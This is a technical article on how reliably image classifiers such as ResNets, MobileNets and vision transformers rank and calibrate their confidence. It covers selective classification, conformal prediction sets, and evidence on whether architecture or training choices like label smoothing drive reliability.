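A network that ranks its errors poorly can still be the better choice. ResNet-152 ranks its errors much less well than ResNet-34, but it makes a third fewer of them, and its AURC, the risk averaged over all coverages, is lower (0.058 against 0.083). The large ResNets generally make so few errors that their AURC is low despite poor ranking.

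For other pairs, the accuracy gain is too small to compensate. MobileNetV2 is 2.4 points more accurate than ResNet-18, but its AURC is worse (0.109 against 0.101). MobileNetV2 has the lower error rate at full coverage, so the two risk-coverage curves must cross at some lower coverage, and a user who rejects enough images would do better with ResNet-18. Likewise, Wide-ResNet-50-2, which doubles the channels of ResNet-50, is 0.8 points more accurate but has a slightly worse AURC.

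Wide-ResNet-50-2 and MobileNetV3-large have nearly equal AURCs, 0.078 and 0.080, although Wide-ResNet-50-2 is more than six points more accurate and has over twelve times as many parameters. AUGRC, which gives very confident errors less weight, separates them more clearly: calculated from the accuracies and AUROCs above, it is 0.048 for Wide-ResNet-50-2 and 0.058 for MobileNetV3-large. The larger network therefore does relatively worse under AURC largely because of errors among its most confident predictions.

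### Small networks do not form a group

The table shows no common pattern of reliability among the networks designed for phones, so it gives developers no basis for treating small size as a warning or a reassurance. MobileNetV3-small (2.5 million parameters) has an NAURC of 0.193, among the best of the 12 checkpoints, while MobileNetV2 (3.5 million parameters) has an NAURC of 0.281, among the worst.

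Knowing a model's family also doesn't help much in predicting its NAURC. ShuffleNetV2 comes in four widths, and going from x1.0 to x1.5 raises accuracy by 3.7 points but also raises NAURC from 0.198 to 0.286. ResNet has an even larger jump, from 0.191 at 34 layers to 0.322 at 50, but its NAURC falls again at 101 and 152 layers. This recovery suggests that adding depth or width does not steadily erode the quality of the confidence score.

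The 12 checkpoints form two clusters, six with NAURCs between 0.191 and 0.219 and six with NAURCs between 0.256 and 0.322. Every family has members in both. In the ResNets, the split coincides with the switch from older to newer training recipes in PyTorch's catalogue, so architecture may not be the cause.

Size alone is also a poor guide to performance for large networks. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, about forty times as many as MobileNetV2, but its accuracy is nearly the same (71.6%). Its NAURC is 0.184, lower than that of any network in the table.

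### Where DeiT fits

Cattelan and Silva's 84 networks do not include DeiT. The closest model among them is ViT-B/16, which has the same layer design as DeiT-B. PyTorch's developers trained their version from scratch on ImageNet-1k with a modified DeiT recipe, so it resembles DeiT much more closely than the original ViT does.

ViT-B/16 ranks its errors clearly better than the ResNet-50 of similar accuracy, with a NAURC of 0.234 against 0.322 (lower is better). Its advantage over ResNet-101 is about 0.03, close to the smallest difference such a comparison can establish for networks that make many confident errors. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and the smaller ShuffleNets all have lower NAURCs than ViT-B/16, so the table does not support a general claim that transformers rank their errors better than convolutional networks.

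How well this applies to DeiT depends on the variant. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation, including the distillation method that DeiT's developers designed for transformers. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and its median gain was the largest of any training method they examined. The distilled DeiT's confidence may therefore separate correct from incorrect predictions better than the plain DeiT's, and the undistilled ViT-B/16 is a closer stand-in for the plain DeiT than for the distilled one.

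### Calibration

The order in the table may not hold for ECE. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of the study of 523 classifiers, found a rank correlation of −0.5 between AUROC and ECE across 484 networks. Lower ECE means better calibration, so networks with better error ranking tended to be better calibrated too, though with many exceptions.

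The correlation could be much stronger within a family, and its sign could change from one family to another. It was −0.74 for 33 ResNets, so choosing a ResNet by AUROC would usually also give a well-calibrated model. For 28 XCiT transformers trained without distillation, it was +0.76, so choosing by AUROC would tend to give a badly calibrated one.

The effect of temperature scaling on NAURC gives indirect evidence of how well the ResNets, MobileNets and ShuffleNets in the table are calibrated. If a checkpoint's probabilities already fit the held-out labels about as well as any T could make them, the fitted T is close to 1 and the order of the images barely changes. When Cattelan and Silva fitted T in this way, NAURC changed by less than 0.005 for ResNet-18, ResNet-34, MobileNetV3-small and the two smaller ShuffleNets, by 0.11 for ResNet-50, and by nearly 0.08 for MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2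 x2.0. The larger changes require a T well away from 1, so the probabilities from those three checkpoints fit the labels poorly before scaling.

MobileNetV2's confidence scores were probably too low. Galil and colleagues found that the networks whose AUROC improved under temperature scaling tended to have a temperature below 1, which raises the top probability. An underconfident network is right more often than its scores indicate, which causes problems when a threshold set on one network is reused on another. A developer who replaces MobileNetV3-small with the more accurate MobileNetV2 and keeps rejecting everything below 0.8 would probably reject many more correct answers.

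A small change in NAURC does not prove good calibration, because some networks' orderings barely change with T. T is also fitted to the probability of the correct labels, which is not quite what ECE measures. Galil and colleagues found networks whose ECE got worse after temperature scaling.

Published calibration scores for these architectures are also easy to misread. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scores 326 ImageNet models, but its calibration error is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of ordinary ECE and adaptive calibration error. As usually defined, adaptive calibration error sorts the images into equally full bins by their predicted probability for each of the 1,000 classes, then averages the calibration gaps over all classes and bins. Most images have almost no chance of belonging to any given class, so most of those gaps are tiny.

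A network with an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0001 would get a combined score of 0.002. Its confidence would be off by 4 percentage points on average, but the score would look nearly perfect next to an ordinary ECE. A second network with twice the ECE and half the adaptive error would get the same score. The combined score can be used to rank models within the study, but it should not go in a table with ECEs from other studies, and a user cannot judge from it how far to trust a displayed percentage.

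### Prediction sets

Selective classification gives a user one label or none. A classifier can also return a short list of labels that nearly always includes the right one. A doctor might find "one of these three conditions" more useful than a refusal. Conformal prediction builds such lists from any trained classifier and guarantees how often they contain the true label. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer here because "coverage" already means the share of images a selective classifier answers.

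The simplest version has four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the network gave the true label. A high score means the network did badly on that image.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. For a hit rate of 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, list every label whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

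Suppose nine held-out images have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.93, and the target hit rate is 80%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and a label goes on the list if its probability is at least 0.30. An image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets two labels, and one with a top probability of 0.92 gets one. If no label reaches 0.30, the list is empty, and the user can add the top label without lowering the hit rate.

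The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the first eight, in which case the true label is on the list. The argument does not require the network to be accurate, calibrated or good at ranking its errors. With 25,000 held-out images and a 90% target, a given threshold's hit rate on new images would typically be within 0.2 points of 90%.

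The guarantee applies only to the average over images. If nine tenths of the images are easy and have a hit rate of 95%, and the remaining tenth are hard and have a hit rate of 45%, the overall rate is still 90%. A user whose images are mostly hard would get a hit rate well below 90%.

Any classifier can be made to include the correct label in its list of candidates at the same guaranteed rate, but some networks need longer lists to do so. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) showed this on ImageNet with ResNets and a ShuffleNet.

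Suppose a network lists its k most probable labels for each image, with the same k for every image. The top-5 accuracies in PyTorch's catalogue show roughly how large k must be for the list to include the correct label for 90% of images. Five labels are enough for the older ResNet-50, which has a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and for MobileNetV2, at a little over 90%. ResNet-18 and ShuffleNetV2 x1.0, at 89.1% and 88.3%, need at least six.

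On this test MobileNetV2 beats ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is much better at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers. Both can be true because a list of fixed length depends only on how the network orders the labels within each image, while AUROC and NAURC measure only how its confidence compares between images. A developer who always shows five suggestions can therefore ignore MobileNetV2's poor NAURC, but it matters to one who shows a single answer and rejects doubtful cases.

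Lists of varying length depend on the probabilities, and the way they are built can matter as much as the choice of network. A common method adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold. Suppose a network gives ten plausible labels a total probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the remaining 990. If the threshold is 0.90, the list has ten labels. Raising it to 0.95 requires half of the remaining probability, which adds 495 labels, nearly all implausible.

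Angelopoulos and colleagues addressed this by adding a penalty for each label beyond the first few, so that improbable labels rarely enter the list. Without the penalty, an accurate network that leaves a little probability on every class can need longer lists than a less accurate network that does not. The penalty makes list length depend much more on whether the network ranks the true label near the top, so differences in list length between networks reflect accuracy more closely.

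## The view that architecture determines reliability

Twelve ResNets, MobileNets and ShuffleNets are too few and too similar to test whether architecture affects reliability. Larger studies that include transformers have found differences in reliability between architecture families that persist across network sizes and amounts of training data. Some researchers infer that the way a network's layers process an image largely determines how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If they are right, a developer who needs trustworthy confidence should choose the architecture family before the training recipe.

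### Depth, width and overconfidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.049. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.165. On ImageNet, the ECE was 0.055 for ResNet-152 and 0.063 for DenseNet-161.

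Further experiments varied the design one feature at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or giving each layer more filters substantially raised its expected calibration error (ECE). Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to stabilise training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

Proponents of this view explain the overconfidence of larger networks by the training loss, which for each image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the true label. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on an image from 0.105 to 0.010. A larger network has more capacity to do this for every training image. On new images, the network also becomes more confident in its wrong answers. If p drops from 0.1 to 0.01 on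 an image it gets wrong, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Late in one CIFAR-100 training run, the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network's probabilities became less reliable.

The results of Guo and colleagues support the architecture view less than they seem to. They said they could not claim causation, and one of the four factors they linked to worse calibration, weaker weight decay, is part of the training recipe. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Temperature scaling also removed nearly all of the difference between the older LeNet and the newer ResNet. It cut the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 and LeNet's from 0.049 to 0.020, leaving the ResNet at least as well calibrated.

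### A newer generation of networks

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found that the most accurate networks were no longer the badly calibrated ones. Three families, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT, combined high accuracy with good calibration before any correction. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as ViT does but combines them with plain fully connected layers, without convolution or attention. BiT is a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets and then trained further on ImageNet-1k.

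The three families overlapped on the uncorrected scores. After temperature scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy.

Scaling can have this effect because two networks can have the same ECE for different reasons. Suppose one network's confidence is 3 points too high on every prediction, while another's is 3 points too high on half and 3 points too low on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.03. A single temperature can remove most of the first network's error, but it can do little for the second because a change that helps one half may hurt the other. A network's overall overconfidence depends on incidental choices such as training length, so removing it gives a fairer comparison of designs.

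Scaling also made BiT's calibration similar to that of the older ResNets. The smallest BiT model, which has the layout of a ResNet-50, had an ECE of 0.0185 after scaling, and Guo and colleagues had reported 0.0186 for their scaled ResNet-152. The two studies used different bins, so such a close match is partly luck. Still, the similarity is what one would expect if the architecture were responsible, because the two sets of ResNets were trained years apart with different recipes and scaling had removed their overall bias.

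### Size and pretraining data

Minderer and colleagues tested whether model size or a larger number of training images, rather than architecture, could explain why ViTs are better calibrated.

To test whether size explains the gap between the families, they plotted each network's classification error against its ECE after temperature scaling. In most families, the larger networks make fewer errors but have higher ECE, so each family forms a trade-off curve. In one pair of ViTs, for example, the larger network had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller one. BiT's curve has a similar shape but lies above ViT's, so at any given accuracy the ViT is better calibrated. Changing a BiT model's size moves it along BiT's curve but not onto ViT's, so size cannot fully explain the gap.

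This argument also avoids most of the bias that binning introduces. The choice of bins can tilt a family's curve, but two networks of equal accuracy have similar biases, which largely cancel in a direct comparison. The argument's weak point is the slope within each family. Minderer and colleagues found the opposite slope in ResNeXt-WSL, a family of convolutional networks trained on social media images with hashtags as labels. Its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

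A comparison of BiT models pretrained on three datasets tested the effect of data. The small model, R50x1, has the ResNet-50 layout, and R101x3 has the ResNet-101 layout with layers three times as wide.

| Pretraining dataset | Images | ECE of BiT-R50x1 | ECE of BiT-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

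The small model's ECE hardly changed when the data increased about 230-fold (Minderer and colleagues call it 300-fold). The large model's ECE rose and then fell by 0.0075, more than the roughly 0.005 that chance in the test images could easily produce. More data had no consistent effect, and the BiT models remained worse than ViT and MLP-Mixer with all three datasets.

These models also differed in pretraining duration, so Minderer and colleagues trained more BiT models to separate its effect from that of the number of images. The number of images again made little difference. Longer training lowered the classification error of an R101x3 model from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028, moving the model along the BiT curve much as a larger size would.

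A training recipe includes more than size, data and duration, and the same study has evidence that the pretraining task can move a network to a different curve. SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained without labels, by learning to match two distorted copies of the same image. At a given accuracy, SimCLR models are worse calibrated than BiT models, which are also ResNets. The pretraining task isn't the only difference between them, because BiT also replaces batch normalisation with another method. But if the pretraining task can change how well calibrated a ResNet is at a given accuracy, the gap between BiT and ViT could also come from something in their training.

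Minderer and colleagues "speculate" that architecture, particularly its built-in assumptions about space, plays an important role in calibration. A convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a useful pattern can occur anywhere in the image, while ViT and MLP-Mixer have to learn most such relationships from data. The study does not explain why learning them should make confidence more accurate. Later papers have sometimes cited the study less cautiously. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), for example, cites it as having shown that vision transformers are "inherently better calibrated" than convolutional networks.

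Even a real advantage in calibration may matter little in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared a ViT with a ResNeXt-WSL model whose ECE was 0.03 higher but whose error rate was 3 points lower. They added up penalties for rejected images and for mistakes, as they had when comparing models within one family. The more accurate ResNeXt had the lower total penalty in most settings they tried.

### The case from 523 checkpoints

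Good calibration does not show that ViTs are better at detecting their own errors. Galil and colleagues measured calibration and error ranking in every checkpoint they could evaluate from two public libraries, torchvision and timm. Across the 523 networks, AUROC for error ranking ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

A group of ViTs outperformed the other classifiers on AUROC, ECE and coverage at a 99% accuracy target. ViT-L/16-384, the best of them at ranking errors, had an AUROC of 0.885. It could label 47% of the images at 99% accuracy, or 80% at 95%. A user with 1,000 images could therefore accept 470 of its labels and expect about 5 mistakes, or accept 800 and expect about 40. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC of all 523 classifiers, could not reach either accuracy target at any coverage.

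No network outside the ViT family covered more than 30% of the images at the 99% target. The ViTs' advantage also held at every size. Two of them, with only 22 and 36 million parameters, had a higher AUROC than Plex L (0.877), a large modified ViT that its developers pretrained on four billion images with reliable uncertainty as an explicit goal. The best-calibrated ViT was the tiny ViT-T/16, with an ECE of 0.0054.

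This is the strongest evidence for the view that architecture determines reliability, because it covers hundreds of networks and the measures that matter most for catching errors. It also rebuts the objection that ViTs look better only because they are bigger.

Some results fit this view less well. After temperature scaling, the ViTs were still among the best, but the fastest versions of HardCoRe-NAS, a family of convolutional networks designed by automated search, had the lowest ECE. A smaller comparison, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022), found no single winner at detecting misclassified images.

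Galil and colleagues also use the word "architecture" loosely. They list CLIP, along with ViTs, as an architecture that does well, citing its good calibration. But CLIP is a way of training a network to match images with captions, and its developers released both ResNet and ViT versions. Its calibration could therefore come as much from how it was trained as from its layers.

### Choosing a size within a family

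Across all 523 checkpoints, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and either accuracy or the number of parameters, so the general trend that Guo and colleagues reported no longer held. Within single families, size often had a large effect, but its direction varied. These results don't support the kind of simple rule one might expect if architecture determined reliability, such as always choosing the largest network in a good family.

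This is why AUROC and ECE conflict in families such as DLA and XCiT, where larger networks are better on one measure and worse on the other. Among the ResNets, where the two measures usually agree, size predicts neither. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with parameter count, where a positive value means that larger networks tend to be better on that measure.

| Family | Checkpoints | Size and error ranking | Size and calibration |
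|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

The largest NFNet, a convolutional network without batch normalisation, is usually a good choice for both calibration and error detection. The largest DLA is a good choice for a system that rejects doubtful images but a poor one for a system that shows users a confidence percentage. The reverse is true of the largest XCiT. Larger EfficientNetV2 networks tend to be worse on both measures, so users have to weigh their extra accuracy against less reliable confidence scores.

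A developer with spare labelled images can often fix calibration after training with temperature scaling, so error ranking matters more when choosing a model size. The largest ViT from a successful training recipe would then be a reasonable choice despite its weaker calibration.

These correlations measure only how consistent a trend is, so a value of −0.90 could come from tiny differences in ECE that all point the same way. With ten checkpoints, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the MobileNetV3 figures are weak evidence of any trend.

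The table also shows that what looks like a trait of an architecture family can depend on how its models were trained, which is a problem for the architecture view. In XCiT, distillation changes the correlation between size and error ranking from −0.79 to 0.35. In ViT, the correlation between size and calibration is −0.67 for one set of training recipes and 0.41 for another.

### Vision transformers without the advantage

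Galil and colleagues called ViT "by far the most superior architecture" for uncertainty estimation in the earlier version of their study, which covered 484 networks. The final version adds 39 checkpoints and limits this claim to a subset of ViTs. The other ViTs, nearly half of the undistilled ones in the table, had much less reliable confidence.

The less reliable group includes DeiT, its successor DeiT III and PyTorch's ViTs, which also explains why PyTorch's ViT-B/16 performs only modestly against the ResNets. DeiT-B has the same layers as ViT-B, so architecture cannot explain a difference between them. Someone who downloads a DeiT because transformers are said to have confidence scores that reveal their errors would be relying on results from differently trained networks.

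Galil and colleagues tried to find what the successful recipes had in common. They compared three of them with four others, setting by setting, and ruled out the obvious candidates:

- Pretraining on more images did not explain it. In eight pairs of DeiT III models that differed only in whether they were pretrained, pretraining raised AUROC by just 0.0016. One of the successful recipes used no pretraining at all.
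- The optimiser did not explain it either. Two successful recipes used AdamW, a common choice, but so did PyTorch's unsuccessful one, and the third successful recipe used a different optimiser.
- Heavy distortion of the training images seemed unlikely, because two of the successful recipes did without it.

The only possible cause Galil and colleagues had left was batch size, the number of images a network processes before each update of its weights. All of the successful recipes used 4,096, and the others used 2,048 or fewer. They doubted that doubling the batch could have such a large effect and called the explanation "elusive".

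They looked for something that gives the successful ViTs an advantage, but their comparison also fits the possibility that something in the other recipes takes the advantage away. All four of the less successful recipes used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, and none of the three successful ones did. Only the successful recipes used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With seven recipes and more than twenty settings, some settings are bound to match the difference in success by chance, so CutMix and dropout are only candidates for an experiment.

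A weaker form of the architecture view is still possible. Only ViTs reached the best results, so their design may allow a level of reliability that only some training recipes achieve. The study can't confirm this because it did not train convolutional networks with the recipes that worked for ViTs.

### Underconfidence in newer networks

If a network's layers determined whether its confidence was too high or too low, networks with similar layers should err in the same direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested this indirectly by comparing three established networks (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and the Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining includes filling in hidden parts of images.

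All three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, while the established ones tended to be overconfident, as in 2017. Hekler and colleagues give detailed figures for two networks, ConvNeXt and ViT. ConvNeXt was more accurate (86.2% against 81.8%), but its ECE was much higher (0.094 against 0.038). If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 77%.

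Hekler and colleagues read this as reversing Minderer and colleagues' finding that accuracy and calibration had improved together. The conflict is smaller after temperature scaling, which cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was therefore general underconfidence, which a single temperature parameter could correct. The scaled figures don't support a transformer advantage, since ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was at least as well calibrated as ViT.

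The underconfident three and the overconfident three each include a convolutional network and a transformer, so the choice between convolution and attention does not determine the direction of the error. Pretraining on a large dataset is not enough to explain the underconfidence, because the overconfident ViT was also pretrained that way. Label smoothing, which deliberately lowers the target confidence during training, may play a part. Minderer and colleagues found strong underconfidence in only one family, a set of EfficientNets, and only that family, among those they studied, was trained with label smoothing.

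The best sign of an architectural effect in the newer study is that temperature scaling barely changed the Swin transformer's calibration. Hekler and colleagues suggest that Swin's design may limit how far such a correction can help. But the study included only one Swin checkpoint, so its training could equally be the reason. On four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, so the apparent ranking of architectures may depend on the task.

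The six networks differ in design, pretraining and training recipe, so comparing them cannot establish which of these differences matters. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the effects would take a large set of controlled training runs, which they did not attempt.

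## The view that the training recipe determines reliability

Developers choose training recipes mainly to raise top-1 accuracy, the usual measure for comparing classifiers. Several popular ways of raising it alter the labels a network trains on, which also changes the network's confidence. On this view, many of the differences in reliability that researchers attribute to architecture are side effects of the loss and the labels. Developers who want to use a network's confidence to detect its errors should therefore consider how it was trained before considering its architecture.

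The strongest evidence concerns label smoothing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, looked through released training code and found label smoothing in the recipes for EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2, DeiT, Swin, ConvNeXt and various PyTorch networks. The papers that introduced EfficientNet and EfficientNetV2 do not mention it, so a network's paper may not list everything in its training recipe.

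### How label smoothing changes the top logit

An ordinary classifier trains towards a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing of strength α replaces these targets with

tᵢ = (1 − α)yᵢ + α/K

where K is the number of classes and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the true class gets a target of 0.9001 and each other class gets 0.0001. The loss for an image is then

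L = −Σᵢ tᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i. The slope of this loss with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ − tᵢ. Training moves each logit against its slope, so a logit falls when its probability is above the target and rises when it is below.

Subtracting the slope under ordinary targets from the slope under smoothed ones gives the extra downward push that smoothing adds:

(pᵢ − tᵢ) − (pᵢ − yᵢ) = α(yᵢ − 1/K)

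This is for one image with a known label. Xia and colleagues average it over the labels that such an image could have. If the network's answer has a probability P_error of being wrong, the average of y for the predicted class is 1 − P_error, and the extra push on the top logit is

α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000, a prediction with a 5% chance of error gets a downward push of 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.001), or about 0.095. One with a 70% chance of error gets 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.001), or about 0.030. Smoothing pushes the prediction that is probably right down about three times as hard as the one that is probably wrong.

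This would do no harm in a network that fitted its targets perfectly. It would give a confidence of 0.855 to answers that are right 95% of the time and 0.270 to answers that are right 30% of the time, which is still the correct order. But real networks fit some images much worse than others. If a network gives both kinds of answer a confidence of 0.9, ordinary training raises the top logit for the first kind by 0.05 and lowers it for the second by 0.60, which widens the gap between them by 0.65. With smoothing, both logits go down, by 0.045 and 0.63, and the gap widens by only 0.585.

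Smoothing weakens the correction by a tenth without reversing it. The derivation explains why smoothing should harm error ranking, and why a larger α should harm it more, but not why the harm is as large as it is.

Xia and colleagues also looked for the effect of the uneven push in trained networks by comparing test predictions that had the same MSP. In a ResNet-50 trained without smoothing, right and wrong predictions had similar top logits. In one trained with smoothing, the wrong predictions had higher top logits, as the derivation predicts. MSP cannot use this information because it depends only on the differences between logits, but logit normalisation can.

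In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis by splitting the loss. Smoothing adds a penalty of α times the gap between the true class's logit and the average logit. This penalty reduces the true class's lead when the network is right, but pushes the true class further behind the wrong answer when the network is wrong.

They tested the two effects separately on DeiT-S, without mixing images. Accuracy was 74.2% without smoothing and 75.9% with it. The useful part of the penalty alone gave 76.0%, and the harmful part alone gave 73.6%. Their replacement, MaxSup, penalises the top logit whether or not it belongs to the true class, and it reached 76.1%. With 50,000 test images, the gains over ordinary smoothing could be due to chance. Still, the harmful part seems to contribute nothing to accuracy, so developers could probably drop it without loss. These accuracies do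 not show whether dropping it also repairs error ranking.

A simpler idea is to make α negative, which reverses the extra push. At α = −0.1, the true class's target is about 1.1 and the others are slightly below zero. No set of probabilities can match these targets, so the network can keep lowering its loss forever by driving the other probabilities towards zero. Xia and colleagues could not get training to run stably with this method.

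### Changing only the smoothing

Comparing released checkpoints cannot isolate the effect of label smoothing, so Xia and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 and small vision transformer (ViT-S/16) on ImageNet, changing only the smoothing parameter α between runs of each. They augmented the training images only by cropping and flipping, and avoided methods that alter the labels. They tested on 40,000 of the validation images and kept the other 10,000 for tuning.

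Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks answered every input, which is the figure that appears in model catalogues. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks became less accurate than the unsmoothed ones, especially at larger values of α. All the smoothed networks had coverage close to zero when errors were limited to 1% of answers, so they were useless to anyone who needs that limit.

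In another test, they added 50,889 sketches of the same 1,000 classes to the 40,000 photographs and had each network answer only the tenth of the images it was most confident about (9,088). The table shows how many of those answers were wrong.

| α | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT-S/16, photographs | ViT-S/16, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
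| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

At α = 0.1, a common setting, ResNet-50's confident errors rose from 168 to 470 and the transformer's from 125 to 260. Sketches account for most of ResNet-50's increase, but its error rate on the photographs it answered also rose, from 1.2% to 2.3%. Each model's layers were the same in every row, so architecture cannot have caused these increases.

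The derivation depends only on the loss, so the effect should not be limited to images. Xia and colleagues also found it in a network that classifies film reviews, where smoothing lowered the error rate but worsened AURC. The effect was weaker on small tables of customer data, which they suggest are easier to fit.

### The two groups of ViTs

Label smoothing might also explain why some ViTs rank their errors much better than others, a difference Galil and colleagues could not explain. They ruled out label smoothing because their table of recipes listed all three successful recipes as using it at a strength of 0.1. Xia and colleagues checked the papers and code behind those recipes and could not confirm that any of them used it.

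If they are right, label smoothing separates the two groups of recipes with one exception. DeiT III without pretraining belongs to the weaker group, although Galil and colleagues list it as using no label smoothing. But that recipe softens the labels through mixup and CutMix. All four weaker recipes blend or smooth the labels by at least two methods. Only one of the successful recipes would then use any such method, and it used mixup in varying amounts.

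Softened labels would fit the recipe view well as an explanation, and they are a better candidate than batch size because they have a known mechanism. This remains a guess until somebody trains the same ViT with and without softened labels while otherwise following one of the successful recipes. Xia and colleagues' ViT-S/16 comes close, but they built its recipe for their own experiment.

### Better calibration with worse ranking

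Many researchers recommend label smoothing to improve calibration, which is compatible with everything above. A network trained towards a probability of 1 for the correct class usually ends up overconfident on new images. Label smoothing lowers that target, for example to 0.9. This lowers the network's confidence in general, which brings its average confidence closer to its accuracy.

Suppose a network is 90% accurate, with a confidence of 0.98 on every right answer and 0.90 on every wrong one. Its average confidence is 0.972, which is 0.072 too high, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Now suppose a different recipe keeps the same accuracy but lowers confidence to 0.88 on the right answers and 0.89 on the wrong ones. Average confidence is now 0.881. With all the predictions in one bin, ECE improves from 0.072 to 0.019, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

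Real cases are less extreme but follow the same pattern. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several training methods used to improve calibration. One was mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and blends the labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% car has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for car. Another was focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently.

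Four networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the same optimiser and schedule, three times for each method. ConvMixer is a convolutional network that first cuts the image into patches. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 |
| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 |
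| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 |

Label smoothing worsened every network's score by 0.06 to 0.09, far more than the 0.025 gap between the best and worst networks under ordinary training. Mixup worsened all four networks' scores by less, and it improved calibration, lowering ResNet-110's ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 and DenseNet's from 0.030 to 0.014. ResNet-110's calibration improved because its confidence fell overall, but this left its correct answers underconfident and, considered alone, worse calibrated.

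The losses were smaller on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-110, WideResNet and DenseNet lost only 0.01 to 0.02 with label smoothing. Label smoothing also caused a loss on ImageNet with a ResNet-18. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same with a ResNet-50 in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, an extended version of the study.

Mixup can make a network's confidence scores less informative even as it raises accuracy. In the extended study, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.9% to 96.7% but lowered its AUROC from 0.931 to 0.908. A lower AUROC alone could mean only that mixup had removed easy errors, which would not make the network less useful. But the network's AURC also got worse, from 0.0048 to 0.0053, although higher accuracy should have improved it.

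Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting a network's avoidable loss into two parts. Calibration loss measures the gap between a stated confidence and the average accuracy at that confidence. Grouping loss measures how much images with the same stated confidence differ in their real chance of being classified correctly. If a network gives 0.8 confidence to a hundred images, and half are certain to be classified correctly while the other half have a 60% chance, it is perfectly calibrated at that level but gives easy and hard images the same confidence. Methods that lower confidence everywhere reduce calibration loss but can increase grouping loss.

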